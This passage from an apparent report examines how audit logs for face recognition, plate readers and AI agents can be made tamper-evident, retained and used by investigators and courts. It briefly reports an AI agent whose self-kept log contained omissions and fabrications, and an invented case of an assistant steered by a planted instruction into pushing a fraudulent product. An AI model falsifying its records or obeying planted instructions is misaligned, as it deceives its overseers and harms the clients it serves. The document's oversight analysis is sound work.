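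Under Janssen's criterion, a log can be used to answer such a question only if it contains both a label that connects each event to a legal category and the relation on which the answer depends. The label might record that the click was an exercise of authority to refuse, and the relation might be that the arrest could not go ahead until she clicked. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help if these were never in it. In search 4417, the approval field contains both, because it records that Inspector Kaur could refuse and that the warrant form stayed locked until she answered.

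The log should also record whether corroborating evidence is independent of the software. In Randal Quran Reid's case, a log that gave "identification by another police force" as the basis for the second warrant would have looked like independent support. To show that it wasn't, the log would have had to record that the other force got the name from a face search. The entry for search 4417 records that Marsh found the drill by its serial number, independently of the software.

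Janssen says his criterion is necessary but not sufficient, since people can label events falsely or leave them out. A detective who types "independent" next to a photo line-up has supplied a label, so the log should record how the detective obtained the evidence and leave the classification to someone else. Janssen also accepts that the criterion may be trivial if real logs already contain what it asks for. He plans to test the criterion by giving three panels of experts the same cases with a basic log, a log that also records where information came from, or a log with both the labels and the relations. If the experts with the basic log answer as accurately as those with the fullest one, the criterion is wrong or trivial for such cases. He has not yet reported results.

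## How should logs be protected, and how long should they be kept?

Suppose a log shows that a reviewer rejected a face match and a detective requested a warrant anyway. If the arrested man sues, that entry may be the best evidence against the police, who run the computer that holds it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on logs for AI agents, raises the same problem with Amazon's cloud logging service. Customers can check whether anyone has altered a log, but the check relies on Amazon, so it fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute.

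A log therefore needs protection that an outsider can check without trusting the agency. It also has to last until someone needs it.

### Linking each entry to the one before

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets users add entries but not change or delete them. A reviewer who makes a typing error adds a correction, and the original entry stays. The restriction stops ordinary users from altering the log, but an administrator who controls the computer may be able to switch it off.

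Cryptographic hashes let an auditor detect changes that the storage did not prevent. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

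In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash of the entry before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses a formula that simplifies to:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ∥ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The chain below has three entries, with invented hashes cut to three characters.

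| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:05, search returned eight faces | 000 | 3f8 |
| 2 | 10:12, reviewer rejected all eight | 3f8 | a17 |
| 3 | 11:40, detective requested a warrant for face B | a17 | c62 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "reviewer chose B". An auditor hashes the new text together with 3f8 and gets, say, e09. The log has a17, so she knows something is wrong. The forger can replace a17 with e09, but entry 3 still lists a17 as the previous hash. If he corrects that too, entry 3's hash changes from c62 to, say, 5d4.

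Now every link fits again, and only someone who kept a copy of c62 can tell that the log has changed. A longer chain gives little extra protection, because a computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for screening genetic designs, suggests including a secret key in the calculation. A clerk who can edit the log but doesn't have the key then can't rebuild the chain, though an administrator with both edit access and the key still can.

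Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the detective deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. The checking function in *PerceptFence* (2026), software that limits what screen-sharing AI assistants can see, even accepts an empty log. An auditor therefore needs to get the latest hash and the number of entries from someone other than the log's keeper.

### One record out of a million

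A defence lawyer may want proof that the entry about her client was in the log all along. With a simple hash chain, she would have to recalculate every later link, but the police can't give her the whole log because it contains other people's cases.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining the entries' hashes in pairs. With four entries, the software hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes h1 with h2 to get h12, and h3 with h4 to get h34. Finally, it hashes h12 with h34 to get a single hash called the root, which the police give to an outside body.

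To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the police give the lawyer entry 3, h4 and h12. She hashes entry 3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, and combines h34 with h12. If the result matches the root that the outside body holds, entry 3 was in the log when the police handed over the root, and nobody has changed the entry since.

That proof took two hashes for four entries. Each doubling of the log adds only one more:

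hashes in the proof = log₂(number of entries), rounded up

For a log of a million entries, the lawyer needs 20 hashes (log₂ of a million is about 19.9), which take up 640 bytes. She learns nothing readable about the other 999,999 entries. Florida's face database handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), so filling such a log would take about ten years at one entry per search.

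Signing log records and checking them takes little computing time. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds and checked one proof in about 4 microseconds.

### An unaltered log can still be wrong

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, such as when a reviewer glances at one face and types "compared all eight". It also can't detect that an event was never logged.

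A hash chain can reveal changes to a finished log, but not whether the record was already false or incomplete when the chain was built. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) made random changes to a hash-chained log in 2,000 trials, and the check caught every one, with an overhead of tens of microseconds per event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which the software running an AI agent kept the log about itself. A hash chain caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications in that log, while a second log, kept outside the agent's software, caught all 28.

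*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also points out that proving a breach is easier than proving compliance. One genuine entry showing a warrant request after a rejection can prove that a detective broke the rules, but a log without such entries doesn't prove that everyone followed the rules, because someone may have left violations out.

To check for missing cases, an auditor needs a record that the police force doesn't control. In Florida, one sheriff's office runs the face database, and at least 196 agencies had access to it in 2022. If that office counted 212 searches by a force whose own log had 205, the auditor would know to look for the seven missing searches. But someone has to compare the two records, and the ACLU believes the office doesn't audit how other agencies use the database.

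### Giving evidence to an outsider

An outside timestamp makes it much harder to rebuild a hash chain unnoticed. The police send the latest hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The service receives no faces or names. Someone who rebuilds the log in June can't get a genuine March timestamp for the new hash.

*Mandato* recommends a "qualified" timestamp, which comes from a provider approved under EU rules, because the law then presumes that the stamped data is intact, although the data could still be false. With only one stamp a day, someone can still rewrite that day's entries before the stamp is applied.

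A timestamp can show that a log has changed, but restoring the original requires a full copy held by another body, such as a court or an inspectorate. That copy is a second store of sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse. The police could reduce that risk by encrypting the copy and giving the key to a third body.

Beshane warns that whoever controls the signing key can keep two versions of a log and show them to different people. Each version would pass its own checks. The court and the inspectorate can expose this by comparing the latest hashes they hold.

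Sequence numbers help auditors find missing entries. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, every log entry has a number, and the checking software distinguishes a missing entry from an altered one. If a log goes from search 4418 to search 4420, the auditor can ask what happened to 4419. But a force's own log doesn't number searches run on another force's account. Fargo police received Angela Lipps's name from such a search, so a force should also log the results it receives from others.

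### Writing the record before anyone acts

A log can lose an entry without any wrongdoing. When software saves a record, the computer often holds it in temporary memory before writing it to permanent storage. If the software releases a name to a detective and the power fails before the entry is written to permanent storage, the log will have no record that the detective received the name.

The remedy is durable logging, in which the system saves each record to permanent storage before doing anything else. Beshane measured the performance overhead using a program that checks AI requests against a fixed rule, running on one laptop-class processor with four requests in progress at once.

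| What the system did before answering | Typical wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the rule, with no record | 0.001 milliseconds | about 1.7 million |
| Made a signed record without waiting for permanent storage | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Waited for the record to reach permanent storage | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Durable logging was about 113 times slower than logging without the wait, which could be a serious problem for a busy website. But 16 milliseconds makes no difference to a face search that a reviewer will study for several minutes. At 242 records a second, Florida could log its 8,000 monthly searches in 33 seconds.

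A live camera that scanned thousands of faces a second would exceed that rate if it logged every face, but it only needs a durable entry for each alert and a running count of the other faces. Running more requests at once did not speed up logging in Beshane's test, because records were given sequence numbers one at a time. The test used one machine and left out network delays, so a real police system could be slower.

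Beshane's program returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record reached permanent storage. A police force could print the receipt's number on the warrant application and give the receipt to the defence. If the force later couldn't produce the matching record, the defence would have proof that the record had existed.

When the program can't write to its log, it stops accepting new requests instead of continuing with a gap in the record. A police force that copied this rule would need a backup for emergencies, such as a numbered paper form that someone later enters into the log and marks as late. Otherwise a full disk could stop officers from acting on an alert about an armed man, and they would soon find ways to bypass the log.

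### Who may open the log

Reading one log entry is much less intrusive than searching them all, so a detective should be able to read the entries for his own cases without being able to search everyone else's. The permissions below are one way to separate reading from searching.

| Person | Read | Search | Export | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Her current case, without the other reviewer's answer until she has given hers | No | No | No |
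| Detective | His own cases, after review | By case number | To the prosecutor | No |
| Independent auditor | Everything | Everything | Samples without names | No |
| System administrator | Encrypted entries only | No | Encrypted backups | On schedule, with a second person's approval |
| Defence lawyer | Her client's case, through disclosure | No | Her client's case | No |

The system should log every use of these permissions. An access record can show that the second reviewer opened the first reviewer's answer before giving her own, so her review wasn't blind. The administrators whose actions appear in the access log should not be able to edit it, so another body should hold a copy.

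People should also have to give a reason for each search, since the reason may reveal misuse. The ACLU's complaint describes how journalists used Florida's public records law to find face searches of demonstrators after the killing of George Floyd. Police had entered reasons such as "possible protest organizer" and "protest".

Outside regulators need access too. Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, police must document each face search of recorded footage in the relevant police file and show the record to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request. Police may withhold sensitive operational data, according to the European Commission's text.

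### Why six months is too short

The AI Act requires both the companies that provide high-risk systems and the agencies that use them to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, and Article 26(6) covers deployers.

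The six-month minimum is easier to check than the requirement that the retention period be "appropriate". In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for gaps in organisations' compliance with the Act. The software correctly identified every retention failure in the test by comparing the stated period with six months. A police force that deleted its logs after six months and a day would pass that check, whether or not the period suited police work.

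Robert Dillon's case shows why keeping logs for six months might not be long enough. The AI Act doesn't apply in Florida, but the dates are a useful test. The crime took place on 2 November 2023, and the detective received the face search result on 15 December. A log kept for only six months could have been deleted by 15 June 2024, more than two months before officers arrested Dillon on 26 August. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October 2024, and he sued on 10 June 2026.

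| Retention rule | Earliest deletion | Log available at arrest? | Log available when he sued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months after the search result | June 2024 | No | No |
| Six months after the last activity in the case | July 2024 | No | No |
| Six months after prosecutors drop the charges | April 2025 | Yes | No |
| Two years after prosecutors drop the charges | October 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The second rule fails because the case was inactive from 19 January until 31 July 2024, when the detective sent his warrant request. A system that deleted inactive cases after six months would have erased the search log 12 days earlier. The detective would still have had the name and the score in his notes, but the prosecutor could no longer have asked to see the other candidates. An agency can prevent this by refusing to seek a warrant based on any search whose log no longer exists.

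If a log's retention is tied to the case file, the log is kept for as long as the investigation stays open. For an unsolved murder, that may mean storing the faces of uninvolved people for decades. Expunging an arrest record can also destroy evidence that the person arrested needs. Dillon's arrest record took nearly a year to expunge, according to the ACLU. If the police had deleted the search log with it, he might have lost the evidence before he sued.

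The other option is to keep the log until the legal deadline for suing (the limitation period) has passed. These deadlines vary by place and type of claim, and may run from the arrest or only from the end of the prosecution. Dillon sued more than 19 months after prosecutors dropped the charges, so a log kept for only 19 months after that date would have been deleted before the suit. An agency should add a few months to the deadline, because someone may sue on the last day and the police may not hear about it immediately.

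Limitation periods work for people who know they have a claim, but a man who pleaded guilty after a false match may not learn about the search until years later. The agency should therefore keep the log of any search that contributed to a conviction for at least as long as the sentence and any appeal last. For other arrests, it should keep the log until the case closes or the limitation period ends, whichever is later. A duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit can extend these periods, but it doesn't help if the agency has already deleted the log.

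### The privacy cost of keeping everything

If each of Florida's 8,000 monthly searches returned eight faces and at least seven were of the wrong person, the logs would gain at least 56,000 entries a month about the wrong people. That comes to about 1.7 million entries over the two and a half years between Dillon's search and his lawsuit, though many people would appear more than once.

Repeated appearances in face-search logs can make a person look suspicious. A deputy in Dillon's home county also identified him as a suspect through a face search while investigating an altercation at a bar in April 2023. An officer who found both searches under his name might take him for a regular offender, when his face may just resemble many others. Prompts to report-writing software can be just as sensitive, since they may describe a victim's injuries or name a child who saw a crime.

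The six-month minimum doesn't allow police to keep all this data indefinitely. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. That law generally requires agencies to collect only what they need and keep it no longer than necessary.

But deleting data to protect privacy can make unfairness harder to find. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites a British court case about South Wales Police's use of face recognition. The system deleted pictures of people it hadn't recognised, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Several compromises keep part of the evidence, but each has drawbacks.

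| Compromise | Benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Store faces and decisions separately, with another body holding the list that links them | A thief who opens one store can't connect a face with a case | Investigators need more permissions, and losing the list makes both stores much less useful |
| Delete pictures early and keep their hashes | Police no longer hold pictures of people they never charged | Nobody can compare the faces or judge the image quality again |
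| Delete the contents and log the deletion | An auditor can tell scheduled deletion from tampering | The contents are gone, and the remaining entry still reveals that a search took place |

A hash can confirm which picture was searched only if someone still has an exact copy of that picture. The ACLU believes that the search for Dillon used photographs an officer took of a screen with a phone. If the sheriff's office had kept only the probe's hash, Dillon's lawyers could have compared it with hashes of the photographs attached to the officer's report. A match would have shown which photograph was searched. But if someone had cropped or resized the photograph before the search, the hashes would have differed, and the lawyers would have learned very little.

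Hashing alone doesn't protect short pieces of information that are easy to guess, such as birth dates. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a computer can hash them all and find the match almost instantly. Adding a long random number to each date before hashing it prevents this, provided the agency keeps the number secret.

Deleting an entry normally breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from hashes of the contents instead of the contents themselves. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction, and the chain still passes its check. This method would also suit a search that a judge refuses to authorise under Article 26(10). Police must then delete the linked personal data, but an inspector may still want to know that they ran the search.

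Early deletion is reasonable for faces that reviewers rejected and police never investigated, once an independent examiner has checked a random sample. The examiner could also record each person's approximate age, sex and ethnicity, so that the agency could delete the pictures but keep totals showing whether false alerts fell more heavily on one group. However, nobody could then check the examiner's judgements.

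### When people start working for the log

Keeping records also changes how people work. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture", meaning that an organisation reshapes its work to produce the records that oversight requires. They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful.

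But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. A hash chain with outside timestamps would make those changes easy to detect, but it wouldn't detect an employee who enters misleading information from the start or avoids the tasks the system records.

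The participants came from an online survey platform, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages may not apply to police, though the incentive probably does. Chappidi and colleagues describe office workers who met attendance rules by tapping their entry cards and leaving soon afterwards, until Amazon began requiring visits of at least two hours. A face reviewer could similarly leave a file open to meet a time minimum.

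Forty-seven per cent of the respondents said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. A reviewer who expects her entries to count against her may write vague reasons or avoid refusing alerts. An agency can reduce this pressure by keeping routine log data out of performance ratings and using it to improve training and software instead, but the agency then needs another way to deal with a reviewer who approves everything.

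## What have investigators learned from logs?

Suppose a woman complains that her former husband, a police officer, keeps turning up at places she has just driven to. His department's log of number-plate searches shows that he looked up her car 12 times. An investigator can use the log to find out whether he was following her, but will also need other records.

She starts with a timeline of the searches, his shifts and the dates when the woman saw him. She has to know which time zone each record uses. A search logged at 02:10 UTC in summer took place at 21:10 the previous evening in Texas, and a five-hour error could make an on-duty search look off-duty.

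Then she checks whether the officer acted on the search results. If a camera near the woman's gym had recorded her car, and he searched at 18:05 and reached the gym at 18:30, he probably followed the result. She also compares him with officers who do the same job. Twelve searches for one car might be normal in a murder inquiry, but not for a patrol officer with no case.

She checks for missing entries by comparing his department's log with those of neighbouring towns whose cameras he searched. Finally, she tests other explanations. If the woman had gone missing, there should be an emergency call from that day. If a colleague used the officer's login, some of the searches may fall on his days off. *The Supreme Court has a message for Kentucky on surveillance* (Brown and Canon, 2026) describes a case in which a federal drug agent ran about 150 immigration-related searches under a Louisville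 detective's login without the detective's knowledge, so the log named the wrong person.

A detective in Milton lost his job after searching for his wife's plate seven times, according to *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026), an article on DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against number-plate cameras. His lawyer says it was a medical emergency. The seven log entries are consistent with either misuse or an emergency, so a record of an ambulance call would be better evidence than the search log.

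### One town's log, thousands of police forces

Since 2025, journalists and civil liberties groups have examined search logs on a very large scale from Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras photograph passing cars and read their plates. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* reports that the network has about 120,000 readers and more than 7,000 client organisations. Police can search pictures from other departments' cameras, often in other states, if those departments share them.

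UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report from the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, lists what a search entry contains:

- the officer and the agency
- the date of the search and the period it covered
- the number of camera networks and devices searched
- the full or partial plate
- the reason the officer gave, and any case number
- filters, such as the make of car

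The entry leaves out the results, so it shows that an officer looked for a car but not whether he found it.

Each department that uses Flock's cameras can download a report of its own officers' searches and a second report, called the network audit, of outsiders' searches of its cameras. Because many searches cover the whole country, a small town's network audit can contain entries from thousands of police forces. Anonymous researchers got the network audit of the police in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request and gave it to reporters. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (May 2025) described more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock.

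Others then made their own requests. EFF collected more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies, from December 2024 to October 2025. By September 2026, the website *Have I Been Flocked?* listed about 243 million. One search can appear in thousands of towns' logs, so adding up the logs without removing duplicates can count it thousands of times.

Some agencies resisted releasing their logs. Denver's police and mayor's office took more than three months to release theirs, and then only in redacted form, according to ACLU of Colorado. UWCHR asked 48 agencies in Washington State for records and received some from 35. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run the reports, "therefore no records exist", an argument that could let a department keep its searches secret by never checking them.

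### What the entries showed

UWCHR compared the network audits with each department's sharing settings. It found Border Patrol searches in the audits of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised the agency to search their cameras. Flock might have given the agency access, or local staff might have ticked a single box that opened their cameras to nationwide searches. The released records didn't show whether anyone had ticked it, so UWCHR couldn't tell who had allowed the searches.

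Investigators can confirm an entry in one log by finding matching entries in others. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE". UWCHR found matching entries in the audits of at least ten other agencies. It concluded that the searches almost certainly broke a state law that restricts police help with civil immigration enforcement. That may be right, but the word "ICE" alone doesn't show whether the case was civil or criminal.

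Investigators have also found log entries that contradict official assurances. Cleveland's mayor and safety officials had repeatedly told the public that immigration searches of the city's cameras could not happen, according to an article carried by IRTF Cleveland, a local human rights group. The city's log recorded 163 such searches in one month, 55 of them marked "civil". Florida's wildlife police ran many of the 163 and also appear in the log of an Indiana university. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* counted 38 immigration searches by the agency in the university's log for January 2026, each covering more than 5,000 networks.

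Other entries concerned abortion and political protest. A Texas sheriff's office searched cameras in Prosser, Washington, and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female", although Washington State protects the right to abortion. EFF found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests. Some officers were investigating threats against the protesters, including one in Wichita who ran 22 searches after a tip about planned harm. For many other searches, officers gave only "protest" as the reason, which is too little to tell a criminal investigation from political surveillance.

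### "Investigation", "TBD" and "idk"

These logs are too long to read line by line. Police searched data from Kansas City, Kansas, almost 1.1 million times, according to KCUR's *Flock data from Kansas City, Kansas, got searched 1 million times* (2026). The headline gives the period as six months, but the text gives it as 30 days. At a minute per entry, one person working full time would need about ten years to check them all. Investigators therefore search for keywords, which works only if officers enter honest, specific reasons for their searches.

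Many police searches of Flock's camera network have no specific reason in the log. EFF found vague words such as "investigation" or "suspect" in about 20% of the searches it reviewed, or roughly 2.4 million. Its later analysis, summarised in International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*, found "TBD" in more than 6,300 searches by over 30 agencies. One officer typed "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone". That entry is more useful to an auditor than "investigation" because it names a crime.

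A keyword count misses any immigration search that an officer labelled "investigation", and publicity can cause it to miss more. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a Houston-area police intelligence centre told officers to be vague about their reasons for searches, to keep sensitive details out of public records. Suppose officers run 1,000 immigration searches a month, and this advice cuts the share labelled "ICE" from 60% to 10%. The count would fall from 600 to 100 even though the number of searches hadn't changed.

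### How Flock and the police responded

Flock's founder said in June 2025 that data sharing was each community's decision. That month the company introduced a filter to block searches that state law forbids, but ACLU lawyer Marlow writes that officers could get past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe". After the Border Patrol searches became public, Flock said it would put federal users in a separate category and exclude them from statewide and nationwide sharing. In late 2025 it began replacing the free-text box with a list of offences. A list makes honest entries easier to count, but nothing checks that the officer picked the true reason, as EFF objects.

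Flock also reduced what outsiders could see. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* describes how several police departments had released logs without removing the plates, which exposed details of active investigations. In a December 2025 email quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, Flock said that network audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description or the free-text reason.

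The company had a point about the plates, which belonged to people who had no say in the release. But without a name or a plate, an outsider can't see that one officer has searched for the same car 12 times. Replacing each officer's name with a fixed code would keep that pattern visible. HaveIBeenFlocked says it used such codes to identify officers until Flock and police departments removed them.

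In August 2026 Flock announced stricter rules, which customers must adopt by 1 January. AP's *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026) reports that software will look for abnormal searches and lock out the user until the department has reviewed them. Officers will have to enter a code that ties each search to a case, except in emergencies, which the system will flag for review. The standard period for keeping plate data will fall from 30 days to seven.

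The case code is the most useful of these changes for an investigator, because she can compare it with the case file. If an officer looked up his ex-wife's car under the code for a burglary, the file should show how her car was connected to the burglary. An officer can still enter a real code from an unrelated case, and the misuse may go unnoticed if nobody checks the file. Shorter retention protects drivers but makes audits harder, because the log doesn't contain the search results. To see what an officer saw, an auditor has to repeat the search before the pictures are deleted.

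EFF argues that police should need a warrant before they search past plate data, and a lawyer at the Institute for Justice told AP the changes were "window dressing". Flock has since announced that it is laying off 28% of its staff and will launch a product with stronger safeguards. According to Police1's *Flock cuts 28% of its workforce, plans new safeguards against misuse*, the company's memo didn't explain how the product would work.

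Some police departments have gone further than the company. In November 2026, police in Ukiah, California, told the city council that they had cut off nearly every outside agency from their license plate camera data. Coryell (2026) reports in *Ukiah police cut off most agencies from license plate camera data* that the number of agencies with access fell from 318 in September to three. Agencies that want access again must sign an agreement to give a case number or a detailed reason for each search and to check their own searches at least every 60 days.

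### 1.2 seconds per claim

Software records review times automatically, so they don't depend on what anyone chooses to type. For example, in March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, through a system that let them do so without opening the patient's file.

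That average puts a firm limit on how many claims could have had a longer look:

share of claims that took at least t seconds ≤ average time ÷ t

At most 2% of the claims (1.2 ÷ 60) could have taken a full minute, because a larger share would by itself have pushed the average above 1.2 seconds. This is true however the doctors divided their time. A police inspector could use the same formula. If a unit spent an average of six seconds on each face alert, at most one alert in ten got a full minute.

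A typical claim may have taken much less time than the 1.2-second average. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or 0.2 seconds each. If doctors handled 99% of claims at that speed and spent 100 seconds on each of the rest, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds.

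A short review time doesn't prove that a rejection was wrong. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. If the policy plainly doesn't cover a claim's code, a doctor might correctly reject the claim in a second. But two Cigna members who sued the company in California say that state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The timing data show that the doctors can't have read most of the files, but whether Cigna broke the rules depends on what they require of a doctor.

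### When police check their own searches

Police in Katy, Texas, appear not to have checked their Flock search log until an officer's ex-wife complained in October 2025. The department then audited his searches and says it found misuse. Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits* reports that the department has no record of any earlier audit. Prosecutors allege that the officer used Flock to track his ex-wife from November 2024 to April 2025. He lost his job and has pleaded not guilty to stalking and misuse of official information.

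The department's policy now requires monthly random audits and a quarterly audit of every officer with access. Random checks deter careless officers but can easily miss a single stalker. If a department runs 1,000 searches a month, 10 of them improper, a supervisor who checks 20 at random has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing none of the 10. She would do better to sort the log by plate and look for cars that one officer searched for repeatedly without a case number.

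Counting searches per officer can show investigators where to look. In Macon County, North Carolina, one deputy ran 28% of the 13,698 searches in the sheriff's log, according to Livingston's *Tracking Flock use in a small county*. He has since lost his job for misuse, and state investigators are examining the case. The count alone wouldn't prove misuse, because a deputy who handled all the county's car thefts might search just as often.

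An audit of face searches has to go further, because an officer can have a good reason to search and still arrest the wrong man. The auditor needs the candidate list, the reviewer's answer and the corroboration, but the Washington Post found that many police departments don't keep records that detailed. Detroit's 2024 settlement requires an audit of past cases in which police used face recognition to obtain a warrant. An auditor who looks for warrant applications that mention face recognition will miss any that refer only to "investigative tools". She will find those too if she starts from the search log and checks whether police later arrested each person named in it.

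### Who holds the evidence

An investigator's conclusions also depend on which records she can get. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides the investigation of an AI system into collecting, preserving and analysing evidence, then reporting the findings. In its invented example, an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can check whether someone tampered with its training data. The firm has the prompts, logs and retrieved documents, so it can look for a planted instruction. A regulator who has only the inputs and outputs must test the system from outside, and can be much less sure of the cause.

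After a wrongful arrest, the vendor, the police and the defence lawyer are in roughly those positions. The vendor may know that version 5.2 confuses men in caps, while the police know which version they ran and whom they arrested. Neither can connect these facts without the other's records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, such as the text a language model was working from. An investigator with good records can still learn a lot. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used recorded messages between AI agents to reconstruct an incident involving those agents.

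Records can be split between agencies as well. Chicago police ran more than 23,000 Flock searches from May to July 2026, although the city had no contract with the company, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago police accessed Flock camera data despite no city contract* (2026). An auditor who started with the city's contracts would not have known that a log of these searches existed.

The people under investigation often write the log themselves, so even a tamper-evident log can contain false reasons. The company that runs the software may have its own interest in what the log contains, as Flock did when it removed fields from its audits.

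Logs don't record what a reviewer was thinking when she approved a false match. An investigator can ask her later, but she may have forgotten the case, and she will know which answer protects her.

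## How are logs used in court?

Before a log can be used in court, someone must keep it and hand it over, and a judge must accept that it is genuine and admit it. The other side can then dispute what it seems to prove. In a criminal case, police and prosecutors usually hold the log and the accused wants to see it. In a civil suit over a wrongful arrest, the arrested person uses the log against the police. The face-search cases below are all from the United States.

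### Keeping the log

In American civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit. A lawyer's letter plainly starts it, and the release of a man who was at work during the crime probably should too. From then on, the agency has to stop any automatic deletion of his records.

The duty in criminal cases is weaker. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, including evidence that only the police have. But in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. A deleted candidate list nearly always counts as only potentially useful, because nobody can say whose faces were on it.

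Courts can order companies to preserve logs on a very large scale. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over the use of its articles, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choice to delete their conversations. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

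In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers suing it a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. It said that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000. But measuring how often something happens also requires counting the conversations in which it didn't. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

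The case sets no rule for police logs, but sampling would work for some of the same questions. If reviewers approved 20% of a random sample of 1,000 false alerts, the share of all false alerts they approved would probably be within about 2.5 percentage points of that. A sample is little use to a man who wants to know how his own name came up, because he needs the record of one particular search. Removing names from the logs would make that record harder to find.

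### What the judge knew before signing the warrant

In February 2024 a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting Blake Story, but the picture was too unclear to identify the shooter. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave the area of a nearby apartment building and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence office, the Fusion Center, which ran them through Clearview AI. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photos, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert.

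The detective then applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's home. He swore that police had "received an identification" from the Fusion Center and had learned that the man was on parole at Apartment 1. He did not mention face recognition or the photos of other people. The Clearview report included a warning that its results were only leads, that investigators had to verify them independently, and that nobody should use them in a court filing (quoted in *State v. Tolbert*, the first appeal ruling; Calabrese, 2025). A judge signed the warrant, and officers found a 9 mm handgun and a black Adidas tracksuit.

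In January 2025 the trial judge suppressed this evidence, so prosecutors could not use it. He compared the search result to a tip from an anonymous informant. The appeal court reversed him in September 2025 and sent the case back because he had not made the findings that two legal tests require. It did not find that the detective had been candid.

The first is the *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) standard, described earlier for Osorio's lawsuit. The court strikes out any knowing or reckless falsehood and asks whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. An omission counts as a falsehood if the officer meant it to mislead the judge or was reckless about whether it would.

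The other test comes from an Ohio case, *State v. Castagnola* (2015), and applies when an officer presents his own inference as fact. The more relevant and complicated the inference, the more a judge needs the chance to test it. If the officer hid a significant inference on purpose or with conscious indifference, the court throws out the evidence. If he was merely negligent, the court removes the inference, adds the facts he left out, and reconsiders probable cause.

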